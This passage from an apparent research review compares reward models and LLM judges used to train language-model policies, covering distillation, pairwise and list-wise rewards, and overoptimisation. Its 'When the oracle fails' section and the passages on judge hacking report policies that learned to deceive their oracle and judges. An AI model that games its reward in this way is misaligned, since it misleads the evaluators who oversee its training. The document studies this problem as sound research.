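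Judges that reasoned longer agreed more with the oracle and, on average, produced better policies. The researchers distilled an 8B judge from each of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning-effort settings: low, medium and high. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring, and their agreement with the oracle was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high proxy scores sooner and overoptimised more severely. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained against the high-effort judge. The judges also differed in the amount of training data, with about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and about 165,000 for each of the other two.

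Distillation helped here, but in Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning did poorly on RewardBench. One difference is that RewardBench's labels did not come from GPT-4. In the newer experiments, gpt-oss-120b both supplied the reasoning and graded the policies, so training against a judge that closely imitated it would tend to produce policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly.

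### Judging two answers at once

All the judges above score one answer at a time, which was the only explanation for the GRAM gap that earlier experiments had not tested. The researchers also trained two pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B, one answer-only and one reasoning. On held-out pairs, the answer-only judge picked the oracle's preferred answer 90.0 per cent of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8 per cent.

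To turn these comparisons into rewards, the researchers compared every pair of answers in a GRPO group and rewarded each answer with the share of the others it beat. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so a group's average reward stays the same even if the answers improve. The researchers therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

As before, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well on the oracle, while the one trained with the answer-only judge overoptimised severely. Reading two answers together evidently doesn't prevent overoptimisation by itself. It could still delay the decline or raise the peak, as the generative format may have done in GRAM's best-of-n test. These runs can't show whether it does, because the researchers measured pairwise policies by win rate and the earlier policies by score.

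Pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware. A group of 8 answers needs 8 scores from a pointwise judge but 28 comparisons from a pairwise one, and a group of 16 needs 120 comparisons. The researchers therefore ran the pairwise test with only one size of judge and one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### When the oracle fails

When the researchers read the answers behind the rising oracle scores, they found that the policies had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b and, in some cases, GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark. This was not visible in any of the scores. Changing the oracle's instructions, including adding specific warnings, did not solve the problem.

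The result undermines the practice of treating an oracle's scores as correct by definition. It is more accurate to separate two kinds of error:

oracle score = quality + oracle's error

proxy score = oracle score + proxy's own error

Comparing the proxy with the oracle can reveal only errors that the two don't share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer has a quality of 7 and both models score it correctly. Another answer has a quality of 2, but the oracle overrates it by 6 points, and so does the proxy, a judge distilled from the oracle. Both models give the second answer an 8, so training favours it. The oracle score then rises from 7 to 8 and quality falls from 7 to 2, while the gap between proxy and oracle stays at zero.

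Distillation makes this kind of shared error more likely. The policies never trained directly against gpt-oss-120b, but they did train against judges that had learned to reason like it. The more closely a judge imitates the oracle, the less independent the oracle is as a check. This suggests another explanation for the difference between the two groups of reasoning judges. The policies may have exploited weaknesses in both groups, and the oracle may share the weaknesses of the distilled judges but not those of the judges trained with GRPO alone. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

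Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they distinguished ordinary overoptimisation from adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable enough. The policies here had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, yet they learned to deceive a much larger model that was never part of their training.

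A falling oracle score is still informative if the oracle is too strict by a fixed amount. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument about a policy trained to satisfy written criteria for medical answers, with GPT-4o mini supplying the reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 serving as the oracle. The proxy score rose to 72 per cent, while the oracle score peaked at 31 per cent and then declined. Fixed strictness would lower the oracle's whole curve, but would not make it turn downwards while the proxy's rose. The argument fails if the oracle's errors change as the policy changes, and the researchers acknowledge that their test can't exclude this. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments, the oracle's errors did change, and they raised its scores.

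The evidence against the answer-only judges is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reasoning judges. An answer that gets full marks from the judge but a low score from the oracle has probably exploited the judge, and answer-only judges are also exploited when the oracle is replaced by known correct answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that replied "Yes" or "No" without seeing the answer key. The judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers, but accuracy on held-out problems did not detectably improve, and under the weaker judges it fell. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, which is consistent with the benefit of size under gpt-oss-120b.

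The high scores of the policies trained against reasoning judges don't show that those policies gave better answers, even when a second judge also scored them highly. The Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, close to the 92.4 per cent of OpenAI's much stronger o3. Although the benchmark used different prompts and compared answers in pairs, it may not be an independent test, because its judge, GPT-4.1, and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may have weaknesses in common. The other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so a policy that deceived gpt-oss-120b did not always deceive GPT-4.1.

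A panel of judges from different developers is harder to deceive. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer meets a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree. The paper finds that the panel's members agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another, but it calls the panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth. Measuring agreement with people on ordinary answers would not have exposed the failure of gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers found only when they read answers from policies that had trained for a long time.

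## Answer-only and reasoning judges in creative writing

Policies trained against answer-only judges ended with low scores from the gpt-oss-120b oracle, while policies trained against some reasoning judges ended with high ones. Raychev and colleagues ran a similar comparison on short stories and got the opposite result. Their answer-only judges usually trained the policy that the oracle rated higher, although their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. The comparison did not include scalar heads.

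### An oracle trained on Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories that users of a Reddit forum had written to the same prompt, and treated the one with more votes as the better. It excluded stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts were within 25 per cent of each other. It kept only pairs in which the winner was the newer story, so that the winner's lead could not come from having been online longer. The winner was the longer story in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so *LitBench* removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

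Votes are an indirect measure of quality, since nobody had to read both stories and choose. They may also be a poor guide to stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues trained a scalar-head model that agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of held-out pairs. They then used it to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring stories from those GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lower-scoring one 41 per cent, a narrow lead given that the two stories came from opposite ends of the model's ranking.

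Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to reply "A" or "B" immediately, and used it as their oracle. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs, all written by people. They then used the oracle to label about 22,000 pairs of stories and trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

### Training the judges and the policies

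The answer-only judges were trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the oracle's labels. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which sampled eight arguments with verdicts for each pair of stories and rewarded the correct verdicts. The researchers also gave a bonus for being right in both orders of the stories, but their later analysis showed that it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the doubling. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2 both become −1, −1, 1 and 1.

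GRPO worked much better than the other methods tested for teaching a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason. Before training, the judge agreed with the oracle 60.0 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 60.7 per cent with STaR, to 64.7 per cent with training to imitate the reasoning of an untrained 32B model, and to 83.2 per cent with GRPO.

The policies were trained with online DPO, in which the current policy generates new preference pairs throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed collection. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice before writing the next pairs. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts contradict each other. The loss is the same DPO loss that Mahan and colleagues used on their judge's arguments, applied here to stories.

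When a judge picks the worse story, the update pushes the policy the wrong way, and the amount of harm depends on the pair. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 per cent of pairs. One makes scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many updates. The other always wrongly favours the same kind of opening, so its mistakes all push the policy towards that opening. Raychev and colleagues derive the general result that equally accurate judges can produce different updates, but they did not measure this in their runs.

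Every ten steps the researchers sampled stories from the policy, and the oracle compared them with stories from other policies and other stages of training. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two policies have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a lead of 126 points gives about 67 per cent.

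### More accurate judges, lower-rated policies

The reasoning judges agreed with the oracle more often than the answer-only judges did at all five sizes. The table compares the policies trained with each kind of judge, using each policy's highest oracle rating. A positive gap favours the answer-only judge, and the last column converts the gap into an expected win rate.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval | Expected wins for answer-only (%) |
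|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85 |

The answer-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. The interval for the difference excludes zero in five settings. Averaging each policy's five best ratings gives the same seven wins and a mean lead of 107 points.

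The intervals come from resampling the oracle's comparisons, so they leave out variation between training runs, and each judge trained only one policy per setting. The eight settings are also not independent, because four of them use the 4B judges. If the 4B answer-only judge happened to turn out well, that would account for several wins at once. The other four settings also favour answer-only judges, though only two do so clearly.

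Policies trained against reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, losing 130 points on average by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained against answer-only judges. With a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the oracle's rating of the policy fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the judge's rating kept rising. This is overoptimisation, and it began sooner with the 8B policy, which peaked at about step 130.

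In a second experiment, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 per cent static accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. The two versions had the same format, size and training objective, so none of these can explain the difference. It could be chance, however, because each version trained only one policy.

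Larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1488 for a 4B judge, 1549 for an 8B judge and 1719 for a 14B judge. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8B judge (1507) did slightly better than the 14B (1451). Larger judges had also helped under gpt-oss-120b.

### What the ratings leave open

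The two kinds of judge differed in training objective as well as format, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning itself. A comparison with untrained judges suggests that the objective matters. Without training on the oracle's labels, a 4B judge that reasoned first trained a better policy than one that answered immediately, with peaks of 542 and 476. Training on those labels raised the peaks to 803 for the reasoning judge and 961 for the answer-only judge, reversing the order.

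Raychev and colleagues suggest that GRPO may have taught their judges arguments that lead to the right verdict on the training stories but fail on the policy's stories. They did not test this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, where they compared judges' reasons with human annotators'. When they rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. On creative writing, the judge gave 24 per cent of the annotators' reasons before this training and 17 per cent after.

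A larger problem is that the oracle's preferences may not match those of other evaluators. Raychev and colleagues took the peak policies from two settings, both with a 4B policy, and had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare their stories. The answer-only side won 17 of 40 comparisons in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14B judges. Overall, it won 42 of 80, or 52.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 42 to 63 per cent), so the check does not establish which policies wrote better.

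The check is more informative about the size of the advantage. The oracle's ratings imply win rates of 69 and 82 per cent in these two settings, or about 60 wins in 80, well above the top of the interval. Some of the shortfall is expected, because the researchers chose each snapshot for its high oracle rating, and the highest ratings tend to be partly due to luck. But Qwen3-235B evidently did not favour the answer-only side as strongly as the oracle did. This doesn't show that the oracle was wrong, because Qwen3-235B worked from different instructions and is no substitute for human readers.

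High ratings also hid a lack of variety. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94 per cent of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A pairwise judge can't penalise this because its input contains only two stories for one prompt, not the stories for other prompts. A pairwise oracle has the same limitation. Readers who use the model more than once would quickly notice the repetition.

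### Differences from the gpt-oss-120b experiments

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the study with the gpt-oss-120b oracle, reports the opposite result. The two studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison between them to explain their opposite results, but their own side experiments make some explanations less likely.

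Subject matter is a possible explanation, because it may be harder to reason usefully about fiction than about whether an answer follows instructions. Fein and colleagues found some support for this when a judge trained on GPT-4.1's explanations agreed with Reddit votes 72 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for an answer-only judge. But Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than their answer-only judges on stories from the same collection, so how a judge learns to reason also matters.

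Training with a reasoning judge can also improve a policy's creative writing, at least as scored by a language-model judge. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with a reasoning judge that had been rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the policy's creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 41.1 to 62.0 per cent. When they also rewarded the judge for giving the annotators' reasons, the score reached 69.1 per cent. These results show that reasoning judges are usable for creative writing, but they don't show whether reasoning judges are better than answer-only judges, which the study did not include for comparison.

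The two studies also trained their policies with different algorithms. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which uses the size of each score relative to the others in its group. The other study used online DPO, which uses only which response in each pair won and drops pairs where the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. The DPO loss also compares the policy with a reference model, whereas Liu and colleagues' main runs had no KL penalty. Neither study trained policies with both algorithms, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

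The amount of training may matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Raychev and colleagues' main runs, each policy trained for about 460 steps and wrote some 177,000 stories. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1.2 million answers. The four highest-rated answer-only policies in the creative-writing study peaked between steps 420 and 460, so the runs may have stopped before a decline set in. Lowering β, the coefficient in the DPO loss, weakens the pull towards the reference model, and it also raised the oracle's ratings. In shorter runs with an answer-only judge, the peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002. Policies that still gain from moving further from the reference model have probably not yet learned all they can from their judge. Longer runs could show whether answer-only judges in creative writing eventually fail as they did under gpt-oss-120b.

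Pairwise rewards are a less likely explanation. Raychev and colleagues' judges compared two stories, while most of Liu and colleagues' judges scored one answer at a time. But when Liu and colleagues switched to pairwise judges, the reasoning judge still did better.

Differences in access to the oracle's reasoning explain much of the apparent contradiction. The creative-writing oracle wrote no reasoning, so the reasoning judges could learn only from its verdicts, like the reasoning judges that failed under gpt-oss-120b. Raychev and colleagues had no equivalent of the distilled judges that succeeded in that setting. In both studies, therefore, learning to reason from verdicts alone was not a reliable way to build a reward model. The results still conflict for answer-only judges, which held up for stories but failed under gpt-oss-120b.

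### Judges that share the oracle's format

In both studies, the winning judges had the same format as the oracle. Reasoning judges won when the oracle was gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned before it gave a score, and answer-only judges won in the creative-writing study, where the oracle scored without reasoning first. Neither study was designed to test whether the shared format caused the result.

Errors shared by the judge and the oracle are a plausible mechanism, and Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this. They suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their base models when stories are unlike the training data, and that the answer-only judges and the oracle may share such preferences.

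Language models used as judges favour models trained on text that the judge or a related model generated. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured an average bias of 23.6 per cent when the judge had generated the training text, 8.9 per cent when another model from the same series had, and 2.8 per cent when the generator came from a different series. The favoured models learned from text rather than rewards, and the study varied how closely the models were related, not whether the judges reasoned. The results make it reasonable to suspect shared preferences here, but they do not show that these preferences depend on whether a judge reasons or only answers.

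Several results suggest that format alone is not the explanation. Liu and colleagues' judges trained only with GRPO reasoned before scoring, as their oracle did, and still failed. In creative writing, the untrained reasoning judge did better than the untrained answer-only judge, even though the oracle was answer-only. Qwen3-235B also answered without reasoning first in the 80-comparison check, but it showed no clear preference for the answer-only side.

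Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made another comparison in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using untrained judges that checked medical and scientific answers against written criteria. The final grader was again gpt-oss-120b. Across 16 settings, judges that wrote a critique before their verdict trained the better policy in seven, judges that gave only a verdict did so in eight, and one was a tie. If reasoning first, as the grader does, were enough to train a better policy, the judges that wrote critiques should have won more often.

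A judge's success may depend on resembling its oracle in more than format. The winning judges in creative writing came from the same model family as their oracle and were trained by the same method, with the same learning rate and batch size. When gpt-oss-120b was the oracle, the winning judges had learned to copy its reasoning. In both cases, the winners were the judges whose training had done the most to make them like the oracle, which would fit the failures of judges that shared only its format.

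To test the effect of format, researchers could train an answer-only oracle and a reasoning oracle from the same 32B model on the same Reddit votes. Each oracle would label the same stories, and judges of both formats would learn from each set of labels. All the judges should be trained with GRPO and rewarded only for their verdicts, which is possible for answer-only judges because their verdicts can earn the same reward. Both oracles would then rate every policy.

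If each type of judge won under the oracle of its own type, the shared format would be the likely cause. If answer-only judges won under both oracles, they would probably have either a real advantage in creative writing or a weakness that both oracles share. Human readers would have to compare some of the stories to determine which. An easier first step, which needs no new policies, would be to train a reasoning oracle on the same votes and use it to rate the stories that Raychev and colleagues have already collected. If the ranking reversed, the published advantage of answer-only judges would depend on which oracle did the rating.

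## List-wise judgements and rewards built from rankings

The judges in the creative-writing study compared two stories at a time. Annotators can rank longer lists, and a policy trained with GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt, so it makes sense to have the reward model judge the group. Discriminative and generative models can both learn from ranked lists. They differ in whether they read the answers together and in how easily their output can be converted into the one number per answer that reinforcement learning needs.

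### Learning from a ranked list

For a scalar head, the standard list-wise loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A labeller picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. Number the answers in the labeller's order, best first, and write r₁, r₂ and so on for the model's scores. The probability of the ranking, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) sets out, is a product with one factor for each choice:

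P = [e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + … + e^r_m)] × [e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + … + e^r_m)] × … × [e^r_(m−1) / (e^r_(m−1) + e^r_m)]

The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the labeller's whole ranking. Suppose the model scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as the labeller. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The model gives the first choice a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and the second 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. Multiplying these gives the whole ranking a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. With two answers there is only one choice, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. As with Bradley-Terry, adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

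*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more straightforward method, which is to split the ranking into pairs and add up their Bradley-Terry losses. In the example, the three pairs contribute 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, for a total of 0.75. It isn't clear that Plackett-Luce is better in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reviews theoretical results in its favour, including greater robustness when preferences are nearly certain, but also cites work in which splitting the same rankings into pairs gave better results. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried both losses on control tasks rather than language tasks and found the pairwise loss more stable and usually better.

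A scalar head trained with a list-wise loss still scores each answer separately, because only the loss uses the whole list. The same is true of implicit reward models, such as those trained with the Plackett-Luce version of DPO in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026).

A generative judge can instead read all the answers in one input and write out their order, for example "B>C>A". If its training data contain rankings, the loss is the ordinary next-token loss on that string:

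−log π(B) − log π(C | B) − log π(A | B, C)

Every probability here is also conditional on the prompt and all three answers. The loss again has one term per choice, but the judge can represent more distributions over rankings than the scalar head can. With three answers, two gaps between a scalar head's scores determine the probabilities of all six orders. A generative judge can assign any probabilities to the six orders, since each letter's probability depends on everything before it. But this design doesn't ensure that the judge gives the same ranking when the answers are reordered or the prompt is reworded.

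The judge can rank answers in stages. In *RankBuffer* (2026), it reads a list of reference answers already sorted from worst to best and returns the position where a new answer belongs. If several new answers land in the same gap, another call ranks them against one another.

### Ranking four answers in one call

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for and whether their rankings stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers to the same question, written by language models in deliberately different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that this answer suits better than the other three do. For example, in an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety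 workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so an item contains 12 prompts.

In the table, "Pairs" is the share of comparisons in which the model scored the suitable answer above another answer. "Best of four" is how often it ranked the suitable answer first. "Consistency" is how often it ranked all four answers in the same order under the three wordings. Random rankings would score 50, 25 and about 0.2 per cent, respectively.

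| Model | Judgement read from | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar head | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3, 235B | written ranking of four answers | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Qwen3, 235B | written score for one answer | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | written ranking of four answers | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | written score for one answer | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |
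| Qwen2.5, 7B | probability of "Yes" for one answer | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |

The 8B scalar model was as accurate as the 235B model that ranked lists, and far more consistent. The 235B model was nearly 12 points more accurate on pairs when it ranked answers than when it scored them one at a time.

We can't credit all 12 points to reading the answers together, because the written scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so ties are likely, and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. The small Qwen2.5 model read one answer at a time and got 43.77 per cent of pairs right with written scores, which is worse than guessing, but 66.81 per cent when its score was the probability of "Yes". The 235B model might therefore have done much better on single answers with a finer scale.

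The consistency figures also need careful interpretation. Zhou and Li shuffled the four answers before each list-wise call, so a ranking could change because of the new order rather than the new wording. Repeating the same prompt with the answers reshuffled would separate the two effects. Only one answer per prompt has a correct place, but a judge that always puts it first and reorders the other three still counts as inconsistent. A model can also be consistent without being accurate. The two implicit reward models in the benchmark had consistency of 56 and 59 per cent, about the same as the scalar model, but got only 54 to 55 per cent of pairs right.

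The benchmark also doesn't compare the two kinds of model on equal terms. Skywork-Reward-V2 had trained on 26 million preference pairs, while the large generative models had only a prompt. The prompt's criteria were relevance, accuracy and helpfulness, although the answers differed mainly in style, and it left no room for written reasoning. The scalar model's result is still impressive given its size. Anyone who plans to use a prompted list-wise judge should check how often its rankings change.

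### Why verdict probabilities make poor rewards

The *RRC* experiments of Wang and colleagues show that a judge can rank well and still help little in training. They found that their generative models were clearly better than their discriminative ones at ordering pairs, then used both kinds to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy with GRPO. The generative model's reward was the probability that an answer beat a reference answer, as in GRAM.

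Most of the generative model's advantage disappeared. With 3B reward models, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.4 per cent using the generative model and 30.5 per cent using the discriminative one. With 8B reward models, the rates were 35.8 and 33.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to written reasoning. Once a judge has written that the first answer gets the total right and the second gets it wrong, the probability that its verdict will be "A" moves close to 1. In a judge that reasoned about one answer at a time, they found that 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. GRPO's rescaling makes the problem worse by magnifying the tiny differences that remain.

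A verdict's probability measures the judge's confidence rather than the answer's quality. Suppose the reference answer contains an obvious arithmetic slip. A candidate that fixes the slip and is otherwise identical will beat the reference with near certainty. Another candidate might explain the whole subject far better but at greater length, and the judge might give it only a 0.7 probability of winning because some readers prefer brevity. If that probability is the reward, the candidate with the small correction earns more.

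Removing the reasoning barely changed the win rate, which went from 31.4 to 32.4 per cent with the 3B judge and from 35.8 to 35.1 per cent with the 8B judge. Because removing it should have eased the collapse in probabilities, this suggests that the main problem is using confidence as a reward or relying on a single reference answer, rather than the collapse.

### Rewards from counted wins

Wang and colleagues therefore discarded the probabilities and kept only the verdicts. In one version, as in the pairwise runs under gpt-oss-120b, each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others in its group that it beats. In the other, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of anchors (answers that a reference policy wrote before training), and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats. The table gives results with 8B reward models, for policies that reasoned before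 answering. "8 votes" means that the judge made each comparison eight times and the majority decided.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard V2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 |
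| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins over anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The headline gains are from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0 to 11.2 per cent on Arena-Hard V2. The baseline in each case is the probability reward that did better on that benchmark, and both gains include the benefit of voting. Without voting, anchors reached 39.4 and 11.0 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a rise from 35.8 to 39.4 per cent is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two rates as independent. But counted wins also did better on AlpacaEval 2 with 3B reward models and with a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

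Counting an answer's wins within its group takes more judge calls than comparing it once with a reference, and the extra calls alone could have improved the reward. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving the 3B probability method the same number of calls. Its win rate was 32.8 per cent with majority voting and 30.1 per cent with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 per cent for counting wins within the group. Repeating one comparison evidently helps less than comparing an answer with several other answers.

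The experiments don't include a discriminative model whose scores are converted in the same way. A scalar head can also rank eight answers, and each answer's reward could be the number of others it beats. If the policy improved as much as it does with the judge's rankings, the benefit would come from replacing raw scores with ranks, which limits the effect of any extreme score, rather than from the judge's better comparisons. The test would be easy to run because it needs no new reward model.

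### What a count keeps and what it loses

Suppose a policy writes four answers, A to D, and the judge compares all six pairs. If its verdicts consistently rank the answers from A (best) to D (worst), the answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. If one verdict changes so that C beats A, the top three answers form a cycle, because A still beats B and B still beats C. All three still beat D.

| Answer | Wins, consistent verdicts | After GRPO's rescaling | Wins, with the cycle | After GRPO's rescaling |
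|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 2 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.73 |

Even with the cycle, the count still places D last, which is the clearest fact about the group, but it leaves A, B and C tied. The single changed verdict also turns C's reward from negative to positive, so the policy learns to write more answers like C instead of fewer.

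The count also loses the size of the differences. Answers worth 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2 out of ten would win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and so would answers worth 9, 7, 5 and 3. Wang and colleagues argue that counts reflect quality gaps because a much better answer beats more opponents. This is partly true when verdicts are noisy, since two nearly equal answers each win about half of the comparisons between them and have similar counts on average. Majority voting removes some of this noise, which makes the order more reliable but brings the reward closer to a plain rank.

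Scalar scores can't form a cycle, but the order they give may be wrong. A scalar head will rank three answers even when it can't tell them apart, whereas a cycle in a judge's pairwise verdicts at least reveals that they conflict. A judge that writes a single ranking can't produce a cycle either, but its uncertainty may show up when it ranks the same answers again, as may have happened in *RMGAP*.

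Wang and colleagues use the vote counts to repair cycles. Suppose A beat B by 8 votes to 0, B beat C by 7 to 1, and C beat A by 5 to 3. They accept the most lopsided results first, which places A above B and then B above C. A must then rank above C, so they drop C's 5–3 win over A. Without this repair, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 0.6 points lower with the 3B judge and 1.9 points lower with the 8B judge.

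Cycles are fairly rare with strong judges. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found them in 5 to 9 per cent of four-answer groups, including 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. A low rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, because declaring ties also prevents cycles. When they tried four prompts with the same judge, the prompt that produced the fewest cycles also gave the least accurate judgements.

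Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of getting rewards from a single judge, Qwen3-32B, with five training runs for each. Their 14B policy started at 49.1 on Arena-Hard. It finished at 48.4 when the judge scored answers singly, 49.4 when it ranked the whole group in one call, and 51.6 when the reward was each answer's share of wins in pairwise comparisons. Discarding the verdicts that caused cycles raised this to 52.9, a gain of about two standard errors. Pairwise comparison therefore improved the policy more than removing cycles did, and ranking the group in one call gave only a small part of that improvement. With an 8B policy, the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 50.0, compared with 50.2 for the judge's single scores and 51.9 for its win shares, but the scalar run used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

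### How many comparisons a group needs

Comparing every pair among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 judge calls, which is 28 for a group of eight. Comparing each answer with n anchors takes m × n calls, so two anchors need 16. Anchors therefore save calls only when n is less than (m − 1)/2. Wang and colleagues used eight anchors in their main runs, which means 64 calls per group before any voting. With the number of anchors fixed, larger groups favour anchors more. At 32 answers, all pairs would take 496 calls and eight anchors would take 256.

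Fixed anchors also keep the standard constant as the policy improves. When answers are compared only with one another, an answer's reward depends on how good the others are. However, the policy may improve until all its answers beat every anchor. The answers then all receive the same reward, and GRPO gets no learning signal.

Using too few anchors weakens the trained policy, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ArenaRL* when they trained a policy to plan trips. Each group had eight answers. Using one as the only anchor took seven comparisons and gave a final win rate of 27.8 per cent, while comparing all 28 pairs gave 32.9 per cent. Comparing answers with a single anchor shows which ones beat it but gives little information about which of those is better. A knockout tournament, seeded with the results against the anchor, reached 32.5 per cent with 14 comparisons. The judge evaluated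 each pair in both orders, so the number of calls was twice the number of comparisons.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that rewards from single-answer scores did not improve the policy, whose win rate stayed at 16.4 per cent. They attribute this to scores bunching together, so that random variation in the judge's scores was as large as the differences between answers. However, the judge received only the final answer when scoring answers singly, but also received the reasoning and tool use when comparing them, so the extra information could explain some of the gap.

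Counting wins is unfair when answers face different opponents, because beating the two weakest answers in a group counts as much as beating the two strongest. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the best, median and worst so far, so it fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results and uses each answer's estimated strength as its reward. This turns a generative judge's verdicts into scalar rewards using the same formula that is used to train a scalar head.

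### When comparisons are easier to exploit

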